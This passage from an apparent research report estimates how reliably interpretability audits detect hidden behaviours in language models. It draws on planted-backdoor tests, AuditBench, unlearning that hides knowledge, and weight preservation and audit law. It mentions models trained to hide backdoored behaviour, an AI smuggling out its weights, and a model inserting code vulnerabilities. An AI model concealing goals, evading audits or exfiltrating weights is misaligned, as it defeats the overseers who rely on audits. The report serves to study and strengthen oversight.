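*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower set of texts. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the earlier version can greatly reduce how much an auditor has to search. Anthropic compares this to programmers checking an update by reading the 50 lines that changed instead of the million that didn't.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) applied the idea to single neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project for Anthropic's Fellows programme published on 23 November. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Their test models included some with planted backdoors, some in which narrow training had caused broader misbehaviour, and some that had picked up a trait from hidden signals in another model's output.

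They built methods that use the changes in the weights to find what the fine-tuning had taught the model, and they report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours. The neurons themselves need no extra training or labelled examples. Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases.

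The second study also covers a hidden structure that nobody planted on purpose. Developers sometimes use *unlearning*, training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap tested public models that had been trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Such hidden knowledge is closer to what a release-time audit has to find than a behaviour invented for a game. But the change was still recent, and an earlier version of the model was available for comparison.

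### From success rates to a detection probability

The simplest estimate of the detection probability is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Three successes in four gives 75 per cent, but four attempts leave a wide range of possible values. The usual 95 per cent interval excludes values of the true probability $p$ that would make a result at least this high, or at least this low, happen less than 2.5 per cent of the time. Its two ends solve

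$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4 = 0.025 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - p^4 = 0.025$$

The left equation gives the chance of three or more successes, and its solution is $p \approx 0.19$. The right equation gives the chance of three or fewer, and its solution is $p \approx 0.99$. The game's result is therefore compatible with a detection probability anywhere from about 19 to 99 per cent.

The 75 per cent success rate combines two kinds of audit. All three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, which gives an interval of 29 to 100 per cent. The one team without that access failed, which is compatible with any success probability up to 97.5 per cent. Auditors at an AI company should therefore use the figure for full access, which does not apply to outsiders who can only send messages.

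AuditBench has far more runs, but its estimate is less precise than their number suggests. If all 896 runs were independent, the margin around the 35.5 per cent for chat would be about 3 points either way. But some behaviours are much easier to find than others. Chat revealed a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and its habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. If the auditor always found some behaviours and never found the rest, repeating the runs would add no information about other behaviours. There would in effect be only 14 observations, and the margin would be

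$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.355 \times 0.645}{14}} \approx 0.25$$

or 25 points. The real margin for a new behaviour of a similar kind lies somewhere between 3 and 25 points. The benchmark for natural language autoencoders has only one hidden motive, so more runs would make the success rate for that motive more precise but would say little about the next one.

An average also depends on the mixture of models. If a share $w_k$ of hidden behaviours is of kind $k$, and auditors find that kind with probability $p_k$, the overall detection probability is

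$$p = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

With the best tool in AuditBench, the auditor succeeded in about 85 per cent of runs on the half of the models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents. The overall success rate was 58 per cent, so the auditor must have succeeded in about 31 per cent of runs on the other half, which had learned from demonstrations. If nine in ten real hidden behaviours were like those learned from demonstrations, the auditor would find only 37 per cent with the same tool. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best matches the difficulty of auditing future models.

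| Test | Auditor and access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 auditing game | Human teams with weights and training data | 3 of 3 |
| 2025 auditing game | Human team that could only send messages | 0 of 1 |
| AuditBench, all models | Claude Haiku 4.5 with chat | 35.5% |
| AuditBench, all models | Claude Haiku 4.5 with the best tool | 58.0% |
| AuditBench, hardest models | Claude Haiku 4.5, average over tools | 22.2% |
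| Hidden motive from the 2025 game | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder but no training data | 12–15% |
| Hidden motive from the 2025 game | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with other tools but no training data | Under 3% |

These rates don't measure false alarms. In AuditBench, one correct guess out of ten counted as a success. Auditors who reported ten suspicions about every model might find many real problems, but their reports would be of little use in deciding what to release. A full test would also include models with nothing planted and count how often auditors reported a problem in them.

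### Whether the estimate applies to structure nobody planted

Most late discoveries concern structure that formed during a model's main training and that nobody had told researchers to look for. Planted behaviours differ from such structure in several ways, some of which make the estimated detection probability too high and others too low.

The behaviours in these tests came from recent, narrow training, which probably makes the estimate too high. Such training can leave traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text. If researchers fine-tune a model on precise techniques for baking cakes, for example, the change in its activations on the first few words of a random web page can point to the words "precision" and "cake". Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit than ones in which a problem developed more diffusely. However, none of their tools compared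 a model with its earlier version, so their scores benefited less from the recent training than they could have. Such a comparison would hardly narrow the search for the routing neurons in GPT-2 small, because main training starts from random weights and changes every neuron.

Auditors in these tests know that there is something to find, which also biases the estimate upwards. The agent in AuditBench had to submit ten guesses, however weak its evidence. Someone auditing a model at release may reasonably stop after finding nothing striking, and may dismiss an odd feature that an auditor in a test would investigate.

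The planted behaviours are things people already worry about and can describe in a sentence, so they are easier to recognise than a danger nobody has named. Obvious behaviours are easier still. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 test of the company's pre-release methods under the title "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur". An important limit of that result is that it covers only overt sabotage.

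Most late discoveries are mechanisms behind familiar behaviour, and the best tools in AuditBench don't look for mechanisms. An auditor could chat with GPT-J for weeks and learn that it can add, but never find the helix. The 58 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often auditors would find such mechanisms. The gain from internal tools is more relevant, but it was about 7 points at best and negative on some models. Even that gain measures how often auditors name a behaviour, which they can do without understanding its mechanism.

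Other differences make the estimate too low. Researchers trained the planted models to hide their behaviour, whereas GPT-2 had no such training. A small AI model with a limit of 25,000 tokens is also a much weaker auditor than a company's safety team, which can use stronger models and ask colleagues how they trained the model being audited. AuditBench also did not test natural language autoencoders as an auditing tool.

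A well-staffed team with full access will probably do better than these automated auditors at finding a familiar danger that recent training introduced. But the published detection rates are probably too high for structure that formed in main training and that nobody has told the auditors to look for. More effort helps only if some of it is spent looking in the right place, and the hint that something is there matters most when nothing else directs the search. These are judgements about which biases are larger, and none of these experiments measures the biases.

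### A test on older models

A more direct test would give auditors an older model, a fixed amount of time and no hints, then compare their report with what researchers now know about it. GPT-2 small is a good candidate. The answer key could include the components that carry gender bias, the indirect object circuit, the greater-than circuit and copy suppression. It should include the routing neurons only if an independent team confirms them.

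GPT-2 XL would provide a longer list if Cammarata's disputed interpretation of its neurons is correct. The organisers should accept a neuron's label only if it correctly predicts, in new cases, both when the neuron activates and when it doesn't, as in the test that Huang and colleagues designed for the 2023 labels.

The main practical problem is that many auditors will already know the answers. People in the field have read the papers, and AI systems may have trained on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this by choosing an auditor that did not know about the 2025 game, and the same approach could work for recent discoveries. The organisers could also disguise the model by reordering its neurons. Leaving out the offsets, an MLP block computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. For any reordering $P$,

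$$(W_{\text{out}}P^{\top})\,\sigma(P\,W_{\text{in}}x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$$

The model behaves exactly as before, but a published neuron number no longer identifies the right neuron. Auditors may still remember what kind of mechanism to look for. The strongest version of the test would use findings that researchers had agreed to keep secret until the audit was over.

Some teams should have only the methods available when the model came out, and others the methods of 2026. If both groups find much the same structure, the delays were due more to inattention than to missing tools. If only the second group succeeds, the delays were due to missing tools. Each team should work alone, so that the organisers can see whether different teams miss the same things. The organisers should also check any finding that isn't in the answer key, because it could be a false alarm or a new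 discovery.

Such a test would still give an imprecise answer. The earlier table of delays lists only six structures in GPT-2 small, including the provisional ones. If a team found none of them, the true detection probability could still be as high as 46 per cent, because

$$(1-p)^6 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.46$$

Estimating the miss rate to within 10 percentage points could require as many as 96 separate structures, so the organisers would need to combine several old models or include a large sample of neurons.

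The answer key probably favours structure that is easier to find, so the test would tend to overestimate the share of a model's structure that an audit finds. A low score would be more informative than a high one, because auditors who miss known mechanisms in a small, well-studied model are unlikely to do better with unknown ones in a larger model.

Nearly everything in the key is also harmless, so the result would apply mainly to open-ended searches. To cover dangers as well, a developer could plant behaviours during the main training of a new model and mix it with models with nothing planted in them. The auditors would get no earlier snapshots and would not know which model had the planted behaviours. This would remove two of the advantages auditors have in current tests, although somebody would still have to invent the behaviours.

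## How far a clean audit should reassure, and when to repeat it

Given a detection probability, one can calculate how much a clean audit should lower the suspected risk. Let $d$ be the detection probability, and let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that a model contains a harmful structure. Assume for now that the auditors never raise a false alarm. A clean result then has two possible explanations. Either the model contains the structure and the auditors missed it, which has probability $p(1-d)$, or the model doesn't contain it, which has probability $1-p$. The chance that the structure is there despite the clean result is the probability of a miss divided by the total:

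$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)} = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose that $p$ is 10 per cent. A clean audit lowers the risk to 2.7 per cent if $d$ is 75 per cent, but only to 8.2 per cent if $d$ is 20 per cent. These inputs, like those in all the calculations below, are illustrative. The two values of $d$ are close to the success rates in the 2025 auditing game and on AuditBench's hardest models, but nobody has measured $p$ for any released model.

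People who disagree about $p$ can still agree on how much a clean audit should change their estimates, because it multiplies the odds of harm by $1-d$ whatever the starting point. With $d$ at 75 per cent, odds of 1 to 9 fall to 1 to 36, and even odds fall to 1 to 4.

A strict safety target requires a lot of evidence about the audit itself. To bring the risk down from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, $d$ has to be about 91 per cent. By the standard applied earlier to the auditing game, a procedure would have to find all 39 of 39 planted behaviours to rule out a lower value. The best tool in AuditBench succeeded in 58 per cent of runs.

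False alarms make a clean result slightly less reassuring. If auditors wrongly flag a share $f$ of harmless models, fewer harmless models get a clean result, and the term $1-p$ in the formula becomes $(1-p)(1-f)$. With $d$ at 75 per cent and $f$ at 30 per cent, the remaining risk is 3.8 per cent instead of 2.7. False alarms probably do more damage when developers learn to dismiss warnings, since a model may then be reported as clean despite a real finding.

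A clean result also applies only to the kinds of harm the auditors looked for. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of containing a known danger, such as deceiving its graders, and an independent 5 per cent chance of containing one that nobody has thought of. The chance of at least one is 9.8 per cent. If an audit that would find the known danger 75 per cent of the time, and would never find the other, comes back clean, that chance falls to 6.2 per cent. Most of the remaining risk comes from the unknown danger, because the chance of the known one has fallen to 1.3 per cent.

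### What the cause of a delay implies for the next audit

For structure that nobody planted, there is no measured value of $d$, so it has to come from an argument about why past discoveries were late. A simple model makes the argument explicit. Let $E$ be the effort behind an audit in *researcher-months*, where one researcher-month is one person working for a month, and let $h$ be the rate at which that work finds a given structure. If the rate stays constant, the chance that the structure survives $E$ researcher-months unnoticed is $e^{-hE}$, so

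$$d = 1 - e^{-hE}$$

The table shows the result for an audit of ten researcher-months, again starting from a risk of 10 per cent.

| Why earlier researchers missed the structure | Rate $h$ | Detection probability $d$ | Risk after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone looked | 0.1 | 63% | 3.9% |
| The necessary tool does not exist yet | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| The structure is very hard to find | 0.001 | 1% | 9.9% |
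| Each of these is equally likely | Mixed | 21% | 8.0% |

The same delay in discovery can fit very different values of $h$. Suppose that a structure went unreported for seven years. If researchers spent only 5 researcher-months near it and $h$ is 0.1, the chance that they would miss it is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61 per cent. If they spent 500 researcher-months and $h$ is 0.001, the chance is also 61 per cent. Yet a new audit of ten researcher-months would probably find the structure in the first case and almost certainly miss it in the second. To estimate $h$, one therefore needs to know how much work went into the search. Almost none seems to have gone into finding the routing neurons in GPT-2 small before Balogh's count, which suggests a fairly high rate.

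An auditor usually doesn't know which explanation applies to structure that nobody has found. The sensible course is to give each explanation a weight $w_i$ and average the detection probabilities:

$$d = \sum_i w_i\,(1 - e^{-h_i E})$$

With equal weights, $d$ is 21 per cent. Averaging the three rates before applying the formula would give 29 per cent, which is too high because a high rate for neglected structure can't make up for a missing tool. Twenty researcher-months of effort raise $d$ to 29 per cent and forty raise it to 34 per cent, but by then the auditors have found nearly all the neglected structure, and more effort barely raises $d$.

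The weights given to the explanations matter more than the amount of effort. If there were an 80 per cent chance that a structure had merely been neglected, and a 10 per cent chance of each of the other explanations, ten researcher-months would give a $d$ of 51 per cent and leave a risk of 5.2 per cent. We can't estimate these weights from the late discoveries, because those include only structure that somebody eventually found.

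The model assumes that a month of work is worth the same wherever auditors spend it, although a month on layer 6 does nothing to reveal a mechanism in layer 12. Like the earlier formula for weeks of work, it treats each month as an independent chance of discovery. It also has no term for the possibility that auditors see a structure but fail to recognise it as harmful. Researcher-months are also becoming an awkward unit, because a thousand AI agents may do the work of many people on a routine search but add nothing to one that needs a new idea.

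Amodei envisaged retraining a model and then scanning it again. But if the retraining removes the signs that the scan detects and leaves their cause in place, the second scan will come back clean, and its true $d$ will be far lower than tests on other models suggested. A developer who reports the final clean audit should therefore also report any earlier audits that weren't clean.

### What an audit report should state

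Readers can't make any of these estimates if the report says only that the auditors found no evidence of a problem. They need to know what the auditors were looking for, because $p$ and $d$ have no meaning without a target. Knowing which tools the auditors used and how much effort they put in would help readers estimate $h$ and $E$. The report should also identify the snapshot the auditors examined, since the company may have trained the model further afterwards. The most useful information is how often the same procedure found planted behaviours, which gives a direct estimate of $d$.

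In an invented example, six auditors spent seven weeks, or about ten researcher-months, looking for signs that a model hides its aims from users, and found none. They examined the middle layer of the released version with a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder. The same procedure had found 9 of 20 planted behaviours of this kind and raised no false alarms on 20 models with nothing planted in them. A reader who began with a 10 per cent suspicion could put $d$, the chance that the audit would catch a real problem, at about 45 per cent, and the remaining risk at 5.8 per cent. Because 20 behaviours are a small sample, $d$ could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 68 per cent, which puts the remaining risk anywhere from 7.9 down to 3.4 per cent. The higher risk is more plausible if real problems are harder to find than planted ones.

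A proposed reporting standard already includes much of this information. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for AI evaluations of all kinds, drawn up after a review of 25 earlier works and interviews with 10 experts. The checklist covers which version of a system the auditors examined, which parts they left out, whether they had access to the internals, how many people took part and how long they had. It also covers conflicts of interest and whether anyone reviewed the work.

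Existing reports answered few of these questions. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 on each topic. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluation covered but only 0.35 for access and resources. Only seven specified the auditors' resources. Of the 21 governance frameworks in the study, which included rules and company policies, only 2 called for disclosing access and resources.

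Such omissions have practical reasons. One expert said that time and other resources are hard to measure in a chaotic situation, and several said that commercial pressure to release quickly conflicts with the time an evaluation needs. Writing a longer report also takes time away from the audit, and outsiders may be unable to check its claims. But a rough count of researcher-months takes minutes to write down, and a company can redact details that would expose its secrets.

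For interpretability audits, the checklist needs one more entry, for how often the procedure finds a problem that is known to be there. It already covers how readers should interpret the scores, but without this rate they still have to guess $d$, even when the report carefully describes the tools and the hours.

### When a clean result goes out of date

Staufer and colleagues also ask auditors to state *obsolescence criteria*, the changes that would make an evaluation out of date. None of the 20 reports did so. Some of the checklist's examples concern the system itself, such as an update or a new use. Others, such as discoveries about similar systems and advances in technology, can apply even if the model stays the same. Late discoveries make this second kind important, because researchers made those discoveries in models whose weights had not changed.

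The effort model gives a reason to wait for such a change before repeating an audit. Suppose the three explanations are equally likely and ten researcher-months have turned up nothing. If a harmful structure is there, it is now probably one that the auditors' tools can't find or can find only with enormous effort, since the chance that it is of the neglected kind has fallen from 33 to 16 per cent. Another ten researcher-months with the same tools would therefore have only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, about half the original audit's chance.

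If somebody invented the missing tool, and structures that were out of reach became as easy to find as neglected ones, the second audit would succeed 37 per cent of the time. Repeating an audit when such a tool appears is better than repeating it on a fixed timetable, because an audit that uses the same procedure every year will mostly miss the same things.

The trigger for a repeat audit has to be specific, or every new paper would prompt one. A reasonable rule would be to repeat the audit when a new method finds clearly more planted behaviours than the original procedure did on the same test models. Natural language autoencoders would have met that standard in 2026, at least for the one hidden motive on which they quadrupled the success rate. That was a reason to re-examine Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had audited in 2025 with a sparse autoencoder. A late discovery in a related model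 should also prompt a narrower search for the structure found there.

### Models retire before most late discoveries

New tools may arrive after a model has gone out of use. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). In September, Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that OpenAI would remove the model from those products on 14 October. The copy of OpenAI's release notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) confirms the removal on that date, 174 days after the model's release.

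OpenAI announced in November that it would generally retire models two generations behind the newest to free computing power for better ones, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*. Under this policy, GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached ChatGPT in July, was due to be retired from it in December.

But a model can remain in use after it leaves ChatGPT. Developers can still build products on GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* describes the same arrangement for several earlier models. API access ends later. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave six months' notice for those three models and that GPT-5.5 had no API shutdown date at the start of December.

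| Model | Release | Retirement | Time in service | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | October 2026, from ChatGPT | Under 6 months | API |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | December 2026 (planned), from ChatGPT | Under 6 months | Through the Daybreak Blue programme |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026, from the API | 16 months | None through the standard API |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026, from the API | 20 months | None through the standard API |
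| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months | Paid users, and the API on request |

Of the late discoveries dated earlier in this report, only the discovery of the components that carry gender bias took no longer than GPT-5 spent in the API. It took 14 months, and all the others took at least 44. A discovery about GPT-5.5 would appear in January 2030 if it took as long as the indirect object circuit, and in May 2033 if it took as long as the routing neurons.

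Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't recall it. People still download GPT-2 more than seven years after its release. A late discovery about such a model can therefore still protect its users, but the developer can only warn them and offer a corrected version. The discovery may also help attackers, for example by showing them how to switch off the model's refusals. A company can withdraw a dangerous version of a closed model in a day, but outsiders can't examine the model's internals to find out whether it is dangerous.

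### What a later audit needs

A model can't be audited later if its weights are gone. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally for at least as long as the company exists. It listed the loss of research on models as one drawback of retiring them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi praised the promise as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but noted that much remained to be done to preserve practical access to old models.

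The promise covers less than auditors would want, because it lasts only as long as the company does and doesn't cover training data or snapshots from before release. Auditors who have only the final weights can't compare snapshots, as was done with Sonnet 4.5, or search the training data, which helped in the 2025 auditing game. The company should also keep the original audit's prompts, dictionaries and test results, so that a later team can tell whether a new finding comes from a better tool or a different question.

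Keeping a model's weights also carries risk. *On model weight preservation* considers a model that turns out to have dangerous abilities in areas such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company might need to shut it down at once, and keeping the weights could then be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might smuggle them out. But this is also the model investigators would most want to study. Storing encrypted copies on disconnected machines would reduce the danger, but deleting a sufficiently dangerous model could still be better.

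Outsiders need more than chat access to an old model. Anthropic still offers Claude Opus 3 to paying users and, on request, through its API, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. People can therefore test the model's behaviour, but Anthropic promises no access to its activations and has not committed to the same arrangement for later models.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe a level of access that would suit a repeat audit, in which outside evaluators could run any analysis on a model but could not copy its weights. This would be enough to train a sparse autoencoder or patch activations. They warn that such remote access risks theft and tampering, and suggest using secure computing environments and confidentiality agreements. They would prefer evaluators to work on the company's premises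 but think this isn't feasible for now. A retired model may be easier to share than a current one because its commercial value has fallen, although it may still reveal how the company builds its newer models.

Companies could add a repeat audit to an existing process. When Anthropic retires a model, it writes a report that includes interviews with the model about its development and use. It could also re-examine the model's internals then, using tools that had appeared since release. Retirement is a convenient but arbitrary date, so the company would still need a rule for when later tools justify another audit.

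### Whether the Illinois audits reach a model's internals

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Starting in 2028, companies with annual revenue above \$500 million that train models using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations must be audited every year. A company that fails to do so faces a penalty of up to \$1 million, or \$3 million for a repeated violation.

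These audits examine the company's compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The auditor checks whether the company has done so and assesses its internal controls. The audit provisions don't mention the model's internals, so a company could receive a clean audit without anyone having examined the model's activations.

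An audit under the law could still cover a model's internals indirectly. If a company commits in its framework to interpretability tests before release, the auditor has to check whether the company ran them. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", which might include the test records and possibly the weights, although the company may insist on review at its own offices and restrict note-taking. Even then, the auditor would only be confirming that the tests took place. The audit provisions don't require the auditor to repeat them or estimate how often they miss a problem.

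Each company is also audited only once a year, so a model could be added to ChatGPT and removed between two audits, as GPT-5.5 would have been. The company has to keep the full audit report until five years after it stops deploying the model, but that rule doesn't cover the weights. An investigator in 2033 might therefore have a detailed report on how a company managed a model but be unable to examine the model itself.

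The law requires a company's framework to describe how the company will revisit it, including any criteria that trigger updates. A company could use this requirement to commit to re-examining its models when a new tool passes a stated test. Since the law obliges companies to comply with their own frameworks, the annual auditor would have to check whether the company had kept that commitment. But no company has to make this commitment, and one that fears penalties has a reason to promise less.

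The law does get some basic conditions right. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The audit report has to describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, which covers part of what Staufer and colleagues ask for. Tlaie and Farrell point to a more demanding precedent, the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives auditors of very large online platforms access to source code and all relevant data.

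### Whether findings about old models are worth the cost

Storage is the cheapest part of a repeat audit, and Anthropic describes keeping a model's weights as low-cost. Offering old models to the public is expensive because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. An audit needs the model to run only while the work lasts, and for only a few users.

The greater demand is on the researchers' time, which they could otherwise spend on a newer model. In the earlier illustrative example, if a new tool makes formerly hidden structures as easy to find as neglected ones, researchers should start with the newest model. Ten researcher-months there give a 4.2 per cent chance of finding a harmful structure. If they find nothing, another ten give only a 1.7 per cent chance, while ten on an older model that passed an audit with the old tools give a 3.0 per cent chance. The older model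 is then the better choice, unless a finding there is worth less than about 55 per cent of one in the newest model.

Repeating an audit may well be worth less once a model is retired, because the company can no longer prevent harm the model has already done. If the model has no remaining users, this is a strong reason not to spend scarce staff time on a general search. It doesn't apply to open-weight models or to ones that developers still use through an API. Some harm also outlasts the model. If a retired model inserted vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions, that code may still be running, and knowing the conditions would help people find it.

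A model's successors may also share a structure found in it. Companies often reuse training data and methods, and a model can pick up a trait from hidden signals in another model's output, as some of Shone and Dunlap's test models did. How much carries over is uncertain. A change of architecture can alter a great deal, as it did when Cammarata retrained InceptionV1. But if a successor has a 30 per cent chance of containing a danger found in the older model, that danger deserves much more attention than one with a prior probability of a few per cent.

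The finding also lets auditors of the successor search deliberately for a danger that nobody had named before. They now have a description of it, examples and perhaps a direction in the older model's activations. Current methods are best at this kind of search, and the auditors may be able to finish it before the successor's release even if the original discovery took years.

Repeat audits would also show how far to trust the clean results that companies publish now. Tests with planted behaviours can't fully show this, because researchers choose and insert the behaviours. Suppose better tools later revealed harmful structure in 3 of 20 models that had passed their audits at release. That would be 15 per cent, compared with the 8 per cent that the equal mixture implies, and it would leave out anything the new tools missed. The figure would be rough at best, since 3 in 20 is compatible with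 a true rate anywhere from 3 to 38 per cent.
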